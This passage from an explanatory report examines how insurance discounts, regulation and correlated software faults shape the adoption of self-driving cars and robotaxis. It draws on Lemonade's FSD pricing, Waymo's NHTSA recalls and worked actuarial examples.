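| Arizona customer, 12,000 miles a year | $2,384 | $300 (13%) | $600 (25%) |
| Tesla Insurance at its January 2026 maximum, invented premium | $2,000 | up to $200 (10%) | up to $200 (10%) |

For a driver who uses FSD half the time, Lemonade's discount is well under twice as big as Tesla's, according to the table. Electrek called it five times bigger, but Lemonade's percentage applies only to mileage charges, while Tesla's applies to whole coverages.

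Prosor told Grieve that some FSD users save 30% to 40% with Lemonade. At the Arizona customer's prices, a driver would have to drive nearly 18,000 miles a year, all on FSD, to save 30% from the FSD discount alone. The larger savings are probably measured against what customers paid a previous insurer. In online forums, some customers reported savings, and others said Lemonade's quotes were much higher than what they already paid.

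A saving of $350 still effectively cuts the price of FSD by 29%, which could persuade an undecided buyer. A Tesla owner in Minnesota told Grieve that the discount would have to exceed $99 a month before FSD was worth buying. The owner also disliked giving an insurer access to speeds, driving times and locations.

Drivers have been buying FSD without much help from insurers. In the third quarter of 2026, 75% of Tesla's new cars in North America came with it, up from 55% in the second, as Stumpf reported in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. Lemonade offered its discount in only a few states at the time. Tesla reported 1.74 million FSD subscriptions worldwide, but that number includes people who bought the software outright, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*. Owners who already have FSD may use it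 more because the discount makes each mile cheaper. If the insurer's safety figures are wrong, that extra use could increase crashes.

Repair costs reduce the effect further. Recamara (2026), in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, gives an average premium of $4,149 for a Tesla and $2,513 for all cars, and attributes the gap mainly to repairs, which can involve proprietary parts and aluminium bodywork. The $350 saving would close about a fifth of that $1,636 gap, so a Tesla would still cost more to insure than the average car.

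### The same sum for a robotaxi

A fleet operator has more to gain. Dorn, citing Bloomberg's account of a Goldman Sachs research note, reports a forecast that insurance costs will fall from around $0.50 a mile in 2025 to $0.23 in 2040. Dorn does not specify the type of vehicle, but $0.50 looks more like the cost for a commercial vehicle than for a family car, since the average American premium is about $0.21 a mile at 12,000 miles a year.

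If the forecast holds for robotaxis, a car that drives 50,000 miles a year would cost $13,500 less to insure in 2040 than in 2025, or 27 cents less per mile. The saving per rider mile would be larger, because the operator also insures the miles between rides. Waymo's Californian fleet drives 47.9% of its miles empty, so it drives about 1.92 miles for each mile with a rider. At that ratio, the saving would be about 52 cents per rider mile, or $2.59 on a five-mile trip. That is enough to affect how a robotaxi competes with a human-driven taxi, though saving the driver's wages matters more.

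A discount can influence a fleet operator more easily than a family, because the operator decides how many cars to run, buys the cover and keeps the saving, while a family has to notice the discount, switch insurers and change its driving habits. Insurers should also compete harder for fleets, because one contract covers thousands of cars. *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that insurers have begun to price robotaxis by the mile. But limited claims data and the risk of very large jury awards are likely to keep those prices high. Operators that pay most of their own losses already benefit from safer software, so an insurer's discount adds little incentive.

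### Will human drivers pay more?

If careful drivers switch to automated cars, those who keep driving will crash more on average, which pushes their premiums up. But they will also meet fewer dangerous cars, so whether their premiums rise overall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers who all pay the same price. Eighty are careful and cost $500 a year each in claims, and 20 are careless and cost $1,500. The average is $700. If 40 of the careful drivers switch, the average for the remaining 60 rises to $833.

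Now suppose that 40% of cars on the road drive themselves. Assume that half of a human driver's claim costs come from crashes that a better driver in the other car could have prevented, and that software prevents 80% of those. Costs then fall by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16%, which brings the average back to $700.

| Who switches | Customers left | Average claim cost before roads get safer | Average after a 16% fall |
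|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 careful, 20 careless | $700 | – |
| 40 careful drivers | 40 careful, 20 careless | $833 | $700 |
| 30 careful and 10 careless drivers | 50 careful, 10 careless | $667 | $560 |

The second row balances exactly only because of the numbers chosen. If software prevented only a quarter of those crashes, costs would fall by 5%, and the average would end at $792, 13% above where it began. That is possible, since people still rear-end Waymo's cars. In the last row, premiums fall even before the roads get safer, because the people who switch include half of the careless drivers. Nobody yet knows who will switch first. Rich, cautious households might buy the cars, while people who hate driving or who drink might use robotaxis more.

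Insurers also don't charge everyone the same price. If an insurer could tell the two groups apart, it would charge each group what it costs to insure, and the careful drivers could leave without changing what anyone else paid. Premiums rise in this way only because of differences that insurers cannot see or that the law forbids them to use.

Competition also limits the second part of the argument. It gives insurers a reason to discount safe miles, but an insurer that charged human drivers more than they cost to insure would lose them to a rival. So human driving could become much more expensive relative to automated driving without costing more than it does now.

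Any change will be slow. Allianz (2025) forecasts that road accidents in Europe will fall 20% from their 2023 level by 2035, and by more than 50% only from 2060 onwards. Goldman's analysts expected American motor premiums to keep growing modestly for at least 10 to 15 years, partly because repairs are getting more expensive. Premiums would rise for self-driving cars too, so the increase gives drivers little reason to switch.

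### Refusing cover

An insurer's strongest power is to refuse cover, since a car without compulsory insurance cannot legally use the road. In theory, insurers could use this power against human drivers, for example by covering a teenager only in a car that drives itself. Most American states keep drivers from being shut out entirely by running schemes that find cover for those whom no insurer wants. When only some insurers refuse a driver, competition undoes most of the effect, because another insurer can profit from covering a risky driver who pays enough.

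For now, refusal is a bigger threat to automated cars. Tesla put the Cybercab, a car that no human drives, on sale to a limited group of customers in November 2026. It costs $29,990 plus a required subscription of $299 a month (Klender, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, 2026). The subscription comes to $3,588 a year, more than the average American motor premium, so no insurance discount could offset it. Tesla also limits personal use to certain areas, which it can change (EconoTimes, *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription*, 2026).

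Tesla leaves insurance to the owner. Scott (2026), in *Roamly Targets Tesla*, describes the result as a significant coverage gap, which the insurer Roamly is trying to fill with a policy designed for the car. Ordinary motor policies assume a driver, so they may not suit an owner who never drives. An early seller such as Roamly can charge a high price because it has few competitors. If it leaves the market after a bad year, its customers may have cars they cannot use.

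Insurers are more likely to set conditions on coverage than to refuse it outright. An insurer might cover a car only while it runs current software, or only outside heavy fog. The Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, says actuaries may have to consider factors such as a car's software version and whether it will stop operating in fog or during a blackout. Such conditions could make automated driving safer, but they would slow adoption at first because they reduce the hours in which an owner can use the car.

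Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla promised in October 2026 to put unsupervised FSD into customers' cars the following year. If it does so, insurers that now cover a human supervising FSD will have to decide, for more owners, whether to cover the software alone.

### Regulators decide which prices are legal

American states regulate insurance prices, and many require an insurer to file a new rate, or have it approved, before using it. In its presentation to state legislators, Lemonade called filing the discount and getting it approved "the hurdle". The company argued that pricing by automated miles is fairer because insurers have less need to use age, gender and location as substitutes for risk.

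California has the strictest well-known limits on how insurers set prices. Voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988 after years of rising premiums. It requires insurers to get the insurance commissioner's approval before changing a rate. The price of a private motor policy must depend most on the insured person's driving safety record, then on the miles they drive each year, and then on their years of driving experience. The commissioner can allow other factors, but they must matter less.

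These rules were written for human drivers. If software drives nearly all the miles, the owner's old speeding ticket does little to predict a crash, yet insurers must still give it more weight than the quality of the software. The regulations allow insurers to consider a car's safety equipment as a lesser factor, so a modest discount for automated driving looks possible. It is less clear whether miles driven by software count as miles the person "drives". The regulations have let insurers use a device to verify mileage, but not to score how someone drives, and a record of when FSD was on falls somewhere between the two. The commissioner could resolve some of this by regulation. Changing the order of the three main factors would be much harder, because voters put it in the statute.

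Proposition 103 also entitles any California driver with a good record to buy a policy from the insurer of their choice at a discount of at least 20%. Insurers there therefore cannot turn away careful human drivers to push them into automated cars.

New York blocked a different approach, in which Tesla would sell insurance only to owners of its own cars, whose driving data it receives directly. Tesla filed the plan on July 17, 2026, and the state's Department of Financial Services rejected it on August 3, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026). The department cited a law against tying insurance to other products and had not yet reviewed the calculations behind the rates. New York already allows insurers to price by driving data, so the objection was to excluding other makes. A rule like this prevents a carmaker from using cheap insurance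 to sell cars, which is one of the more obvious ways insurance could speed adoption, but it also protects drivers from having to buy a car and its insurance from the same company.

### Data and the size of the market

Lemonade can offer its discount only because Tesla shares the data. Tesla also competes with Lemonade in insurance and could withdraw access, charge for it or keep the best data for itself. Other insurers mostly treat all of a Tesla's miles alike. Recamara, citing research by the investment bank William Blair, says these insurers would have to judge particular car models, systems and software versions to price accurately. A carmaker with a poor safety record has a strong incentive not to help them do so.

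Allianz wants common European rules that give insurers and authorities access to accident and safety data. It doesn't want the rules to cover everything a car records, because collecting it all would be expensive and could expose drivers' private information. In the United States, NAMIC and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, another trade body, worried in early 2026 that a draft federal law would override state regulation and limit access to data.

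Safer cars would also shrink the premiums that insurers profit from. Dorn values the American motor insurance market at $400 billion. An insurer with a tenth of it would collect $40 billion and, at a hypothetical margin of 5%, earn $2 billion. If automated driving halved premiums across the market, that insurer would earn $1 billion with the same share and margin. A small insurer that collects $400 million could halve its prices, triple its customers and, at the same margin, raise its profit from $20 million to $30 million. The large insurer could not triple its customers, because it already has a tenth of the market.

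This may explain why the first big discount came from Lemonade, whose premiums across all products total $1.55 billion. But large insurers will eventually have to match such discounts, because once rivals start taking their safest customers, the average claims of those who remain will be higher. Competition can therefore work as the optimists expect, but probably only after smaller companies have shown that the discounts are profitable.

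Some in the industry expect the market to change rather than just shrink. Ajit Jain, who runs insurance at Berkshire Hathaway, owner of the large motor insurer GEICO, said in 2025 that product liability could replace much of traditional motor insurance if self-driving cars prove safer. Dorn reports that Jain expects the business to "change dramatically".

### Lessons from brakes

Insurers have previously rewarded a promising safety technology too early. Anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, worked well on test tracks, and many insurers gave discounts for them. Florida required such discounts by law. In 1994, HLDI compared claims for otherwise similar cars with and without the brakes and found no reduction in the frequency or cost of claims for vehicle damage.

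FSD raises a similar risk, because it depends on a human driver whose behaviour may change. Insurers have more reason to give Waymo a discount, because its crashes on real roads have already fallen and its cars have no driver who could become complacent.

Automatic emergency braking had a better record. Allianz analysed 20,000 of its motor liability claims and found 30% fewer rear-end collisions in moving traffic among cars that had the technology as standard. The most advanced systems also cut reversing crashes in car parks by 66%. But discounts were not the main reason the technology spread. In the United States, IIHS tested the systems and published ratings that carmakers cared about. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and the federal regulator that they would make automatic braking standard on almost all new cars by 2022.

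Insurers therefore had more influence through the research they fund than through any one driver's premium. A carmaker that wants a good rating can put the technology in millions of cars, whether or not their buyers think about insurance. Allianz draws a similar conclusion from its own insurance claims. Christian Sahr, who runs its technology centre, said safety systems bring only modest benefits when they are optional, and the company wants the law to require them. Allianz is also adding a safety score for cars and their assistance systems to its pricing.

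### Can insurers regulate the software?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a broad case for insurers as private regulators. In their view, insurers often know more about risk than governments do and have a direct financial reason to reduce it, because they pay for mistakes. They can charge careless customers more, refuse bad risks, write safety conditions into contracts, advise on prevention and investigate what went wrong. An insurer that does this well can sell cheaper cover and win customers.

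Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, doubt that insurers do this nearly as often as the theory predicts. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to prevent losses. Prevention costs money now, and a customer may switch to another insurer before the savings arrive. Rivals can copy a successful method without paying for the research. Insurers can also profit when risks are high, as long as they charge enough.

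Ben-Shahar and Logue's theory applies well to robotaxi fleets. A fleet has one insurance buyer, professional managers and detailed records of every trip. An insurer can ask the operator to avoid a dangerous junction or delay a software release for more testing, and one agreement would change how thousands of cars drive. Allianz's *Safety, trust, and liability* describes a version of this work, in which the company compares decades of ordinary accident data with incidents from automated vehicles so that it and its partners can find out where and when the risk is highest.

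But the largest operators need insurers less than most customers do. They know their software far better than an underwriter can, and they may pay for most of their own crashes. An insurer that demands unwelcome changes could lose the contract to a less demanding rival. Insurers would have more influence over smaller operators, which cannot afford to pay a large claim themselves.

Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts apply more strongly to private cars. Lemonade can persuade a Tesla owner to turn FSD on, but only Tesla can fix a fault in it, and what Lemonade's customers pay Tesla does not depend on how many claims FSD causes. The discount gives Tesla a weak, indirect reason to improve the software, since lower insurance bills make its cars easier to sell. That reason would be much stronger if Tesla paid for crashes that happen while its software drives. Lemonade's research could also help competitors,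 who might offer a similar discount once they saw that it was profitable, though they would still need Tesla's data to apply it.

Both pairs of scholars can therefore be right about different parts of the market. Insurers will probably improve safety most where the customer controls the software but cannot easily absorb a large loss, and least where the customer is an ordinary owner and the maker keeps the data.

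### A driving licence for software

Allianz does not think pricing alone will be enough. It wants the EU to create a "driving license" for automated systems, a common approval valid across Europe. The company argues that the EU's existing rules for approving such vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, do not yet fully cover the process.

A system would have to pass three kinds of test. The first would use computer simulations, which can include situations too rare or dangerous to try with real people. A practical test would then put every system through the same manoeuvres, such as emergency braking and swerving around an obstacle. Finally, the car would drive on real roads in different conditions, including at night and on motorways. Allianz also wants manufacturers, regulators and insurers to jointly run a European database of crashes and near misses, so that companies can avoid repeating each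 other's mistakes.

A licence could speed adoption by sparing developers a separate approval process in each country and by giving insurers comparable results for systems too new to have a claims record. An underwriter quoting for a fleet's first winter in Munich could at least compare the fleet's results with those of its rivals on the same tests. Allianz would benefit too, since public tests and shared data would save it from doing the work itself. Its argument for a licence still makes sense, because no insurer has much reason to pay for tests that its competitors can use for free.

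A self-driving system's licence could go out of date faster than a person's. A person who passes the test at 18 will drive in much the same way the following month, but a developer can replace the software in every car overnight. Regulators would have to decide which updates need a new test. Testing every update might lead developers to delay useful safety fixes, while testing only a few would leave the licence describing software that the cars no longer run. Tests also cover only the situations their designers thought to include. A passing grade would help an insurer estimate how often a system crashes in familiar conditions, but it would be much less useful for judging the risk of a hidden fault in every car that passed.

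## When every car in a fleet has the same fault

American recall records show how faults shared across a fleet appear and how companies stop them. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), usually with a dated account of what went wrong. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is normally a software recall, which changes the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive, without any car having to visit a garage.

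A shared fault can take three forms. Every car may make the same wrong decision whenever it meets a rare situation, such as a flooded road. Many cars may stop at once because something they all rely on has failed. Or a software update may introduce a mistake. These forms can overlap, since a mistake introduced by an update may appear only in a rare situation.

### A flooded road in April

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a human.

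Only one car had encountered the water, but Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. A carmaker may recall 100,000 cars to find the 1,000 with a badly made part, but every copy of a software release has the same faults. The recall covered systems dating back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for up to four years, until a car encountered deep water on a fast road.

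Waymo responded the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo was still developing the final fix when it filed the report on May 6.

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, covered 444 cars. Two of them had hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart, because it was being towed at an odd angle and the software misjudged its path. A recall that June covered 672 cars after one hit a utility pole. The next covered 1,212, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). By November 2026 a single recall covered 4,488, so the number of Waymo cars that can share one fault has grown tenfold in less than three years.

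A larger fleet also finds its faults sooner. In October 2025 NHTSA put the mileage of Waymo's system at about two million miles a week. If the software handles a rare situation wrongly some of the time, the expected wait for the first mistake is:

wait in weeks = miles between such situations ÷ (chance of a mistake × fleet miles per week)

Suppose the situation arises once every million miles and the software gets it wrong half the time. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would make the mistake about once a week (1,000,000 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 1). A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet that situation about once in 83 years. If the company takes three weeks to respond, the fleet makes about three more mistakes in that time, and a fleet with five times the mileage makes about 15. Waymo plans to grow roughly that much by the end of 2027, so it will need to respond much faster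 to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

### Seven cars in closed lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and that five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made the cars better at recognising and responding to closures.

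On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8 it decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel, again estimating that 100% had the defect. It updated them between June 16 and June 29, and began returning cars to freeways on June 25.

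Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days. If the events had been independent and spread evenly over the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, the chance of seven or more on any one day would have been about three in a million. They were not independent, because cars running the same software met the same kind of closure and made the same mistake.

This clustering limits what a safety committee can do. Waymo restricted the fleet within a day of the Bay Area events, which is very fast for the car industry, but all seven cars had already entered the closed lanes. To stop the later cars, Waymo would have had to detect the first car's error and send the others a warning while they were still on the road.

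### California bans Waymo from its freeways

The June update did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo changed its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers dates those three entries to November 9. The next day, another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

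On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from every freeway in the state. It made the order public six days later, Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem before the DMV will lift the restriction.

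The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere else too. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had allowed it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. One state's decision could lead to a national pause because Waymo's cars in Miami ran the same software that had failed near San Francisco.

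The DMV did not have to stop the whole service. Rules it adopted in April let it limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, and how many it operates (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Waymo's cars therefore kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets. A ban on one type of road costs an operator, and anyone insuring its income, much less than a suspended permit.

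Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One covered closed freeway lanes, for which it had no finished fix. The other covered junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed the directions of an officer who was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this fault on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

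Press reports give different numbers of cars for the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. Someone probably copied that number from the June recall, which lists the same number. The 4,488 figure also fits better with a growing fleet that had about 4,000 cars in October.

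### An update and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated August 20, which reached most of its fleet in mid-September.

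Waymo's software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, which changed when that feature took effect. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and move off while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this before the release, and a developer who tested the new prediction method only for accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

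NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Georgia. The first known incident was on September 22. From the Georgia incident and the fleet's mileage, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. Nobody could infer that from one human driver's offence. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On October 30 the company decided to release a fix before its next scheduled update, and the fix reached all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

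The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo did not list any restriction on driving near schools among the steps it took. A week after the update was complete, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo could keep cars off flood-prone roads without losing many trips, but withdrawing them at school times would have cost it more business.

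The fix was incomplete, or the cars had another fault. Austin's schools reported five more violations in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the total there had reached 24 by mid-January, with the latest violation on January 12.

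In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026).

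NHTSA's finding is less damning than it first appears, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. To take an invented example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number fell from ten to three. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rate. Waymo's reply is also incomplete, since police and schools can only issue citations for incidents that somebody records. The cars' own logs would be better evidence than citations. Still, a complete fix should have left very few incidents, and the violations continued for at least eight weeks.

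A company can reduce the danger of a bad update by sending it to a few cars first. This works best for common faults. In the earlier example, the full fleet would make its first mistake after one week on average, but in a trial on 5% of the fleet's miles, that mistake would take an average of 20 weeks to appear. Waymo first saw the school bus fault after the new release had reached most of its cars. Simulation could help by testing the software on thousands of school buses in a day, if someone thinks to check how long the car stays still.

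### How long each response took

Counting the first known event as day 0, Waymo's responses to the four main faults look very different:

| Fault | Cars | First known event | Driving restricted | Recall decided | Every car fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | Sept 22, 2025 | None listed | Dec 2 (day 71) | Nov 17 (day 56), but violations continued |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | April 20 (day 0) | April 24 (day 4) | No final fix by May 6 |
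| Freeway construction | 3,871 | April 11, 2026 | After the April 20 review, then May 19 (day 38) | June 8 (day 58) | June 29 (day 79), but similar events followed |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | About Oct 1, 2026 | California Nov 11 (day 41), elsewhere by Nov 17 | Filed Nov 19 (day 49) | No fix by late November |

Waymo can restrict its cars within a day of deciding to. Much of the delay comes before that decision, while the company works out whether a few odd events share a cause. A single car in floodwater was alarming enough to act on immediately, but a car that pulls away from a school bus too soon can look like an isolated error until someone compares it with similar events.

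Repairs take weeks because engineers have to find the cause, write the change and check that it does not create another problem before they send the software to the cars. That last step took less than two weeks in both completed cases. A single update can reach every car, but it may not fix the fault. In two of these cases the cars later repeated much the same mistake, so an insurer should not assume that an update has removed the fault.

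Recall notices are also a slow way to learn about faults. Waymo filed its school bus report on December 10, which was 79 days after the first known event and 23 days after it had updated the last car. An insurer that relied on such notices would have covered the fleet that whole time without knowing about the fault. To learn of it sooner, the insurer would need the operator to report unusual events directly, before anyone has decided that they amount to a defect.

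### When many cars stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions across the city, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that cars had to wait in the road for an answer. Waymo said it would update the fleet to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

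A small excess of requests can cause a large delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and a power cut raises demand to 60. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Staff who easily handle ordinary demand can therefore become a shared point of failure during a surge, even if no car makes a dangerous decision.

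Baidu had a larger failure in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 of its Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. They found no injuries and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and there were minor collisions. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so 100 would be at most a tenth of them.

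Baidu had not explained the cause when Caixin Global published its report, so it is hard to judge whether another fleet could fail in the same way. The cars may have lost contact with a central computer, or detected an internal error and stopped as a precaution. Stopping is usually safest when one car has a problem, but it is less safe on an expressway, and 100 cars stopping together can block the roads that ambulances and tow trucks need.

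China later halted new permits, but this did not end Baidu's existing service. Such a halt can also hold back companies whose own cars kept running, so one operator's failure can reduce the income of the whole industry.

The failures in San Francisco and Wuhan show a weakness of central control. An operator connected to every car can take them all off a flooded road in an afternoon, but cars that depend on that connection may all be in trouble if it fails. California's April rules deal with part of this. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Because a stalled car cannot leave, companies must also give emergency workers access to manual override systems and answer their calls within 30 seconds. Companies must also report system failures and immobilised cars, which should eventually show how often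 smaller failures of this kind happen.

### Few injuries, partly by luck

These shared faults have mostly caused blocked roads, traffic tickets and lost service. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, and the car in the flood was empty. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has linked the crash to any of the recalls.

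This record is encouraging but short. Nobody was hurt in the 11 closed-lane events of October and November. If each such event had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of 11 in a row without one. The true chance could therefore be fairly high, and it may be even higher because events on the same night in the same place are not independent. Some of these cars entered lanes where a construction crew was, or could have been, working.

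Cruise's crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how one of these faults can cause a serious injury. After a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, the car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, because the software in any of them might have made the same manoeuvre after a similar collision. It had already withdrawn its whole driverless fleet, so no other car repeated the manoeuvre.

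### Cars that belong to their drivers

Waymo owns all its cars, so it could fix them without asking anyone or notifying owners or dealers. Owners of private cars can put off an update, and a carmaker may need them to connect the car to Wi-Fi and agree to the installation. If half of the owners who still need a fix install it each week, about 6% of the cars will still have the fault after four weeks. In a fleet of 100,000, that is more than 6,000 cars, more than Waymo's entire fleet.

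In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them new software to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot, its driver assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate, partly because cars had crashed after receiving it. The agency also found that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse that part.

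If some owners delay an update that contains a new fault, their cars will not have that fault, so fewer cars may fail on the first day. But delaying updates also leaves old faults in place longer, and an insurer may not know which software a customer's car is running.

No operator can call 100,000 private cars back to a depot. The carmaker may be able to switch off automated driving remotely, and in most cars the owner can then drive manually. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so if Tesla had to disable its software, each owner would be left with a car that could not move, possibly in the middle of a road.

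## Why a shared software fault is hard to insure

A fault shared by a whole fleet can cause many crashes in the same year and under the same policy. This makes a rare fault much more expensive to insure than its average cost suggests.

### Why a larger fleet doesn't help

Let s² be the variance of one car's yearly losses, which measures how far they tend to be from their average. Let r be the correlation between any two cars' losses. If r is 0, the cars' losses are unrelated, and if r is 1, they all rise and fall together.

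The variance of a fleet's total loss includes s² once for each of its N cars. It also includes r × s² for each of the N × (N − 1) ways of pairing one car with another. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss per car:

variance of the average = [N × s² + N × (N − 1) × r × s²] ÷ N² = s² × [(1 − r) ÷ N + r]

Adding cars shrinks (1 − r) ÷ N towards zero but leaves r unchanged, so the variance never falls below r × s², however large the fleet.

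Even a tiny correlation matters. If each car has a 5% chance of one claim a year, the standard deviation, as a share of the expected number of claims, is:

| Cars | Independent cars (r = 0) | Slightly correlated cars (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 1.4% | 44% |

With a correlation of 0.01 between cars' losses, an insurer of 100,000 cars faces about as much uncertainty as an insurer of 100 independent drivers, so it loses nearly all the benefit of pooling.

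Insurers can also see an advantage in having only one driver, the software, to assess. In William Blair's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Evolving Auto Insurance Market*, Chris Moore of the insurer Apollo argues that a driverless fleet is in many ways simpler to cover than an ordinary commercial fleet, whose drivers all behave differently. Otuteye and colleagues treat the shared driver as a reason to doubt that claims are independent. Moore has a point about the average year, since every mile driven by any car adds evidence about the same driver. But a shared driver makes the worst year harder to insure, and that year determines how much money an insurer must keep in reserve.

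### What a 2% chance does to the price

If a fleet expects 16 injury claims a year and the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √16 = 4. A 2% chance each year of a bad software release that causes 300 more claims would raise the expected number by 0.02 × 300 = 6, to 22. It would raise the variance by 300² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1,764, to 1,780, and so the standard deviation to about 42.

To survive a bad year, an insurer needs capital, which is money beyond the claims it expects to pay. European rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table applies that standard to this one fleet, assuming that each claim costs $50,000 and that investors want a 10% yearly return on the capital.

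| | No shared fault | 2% yearly chance of a bad release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 16 | 22 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 42 |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | 27 | 319 |
| Expected cost | $0.80 million | $1.10 million |
| Capital needed | $0.55 million | $14.85 million |
| Yearly return on that capital | $0.06 million | $1.49 million |
| Price before expenses | $0.86 million | $2.59 million |

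The expected cost rises by 38%, but the price triples, and most of the increase pays for capital that the insurer will probably never use. A large reinsurer could charge less because the same capital can also support its cover for storms and earthquakes, which are unlikely to strike in the same year as the software fault.

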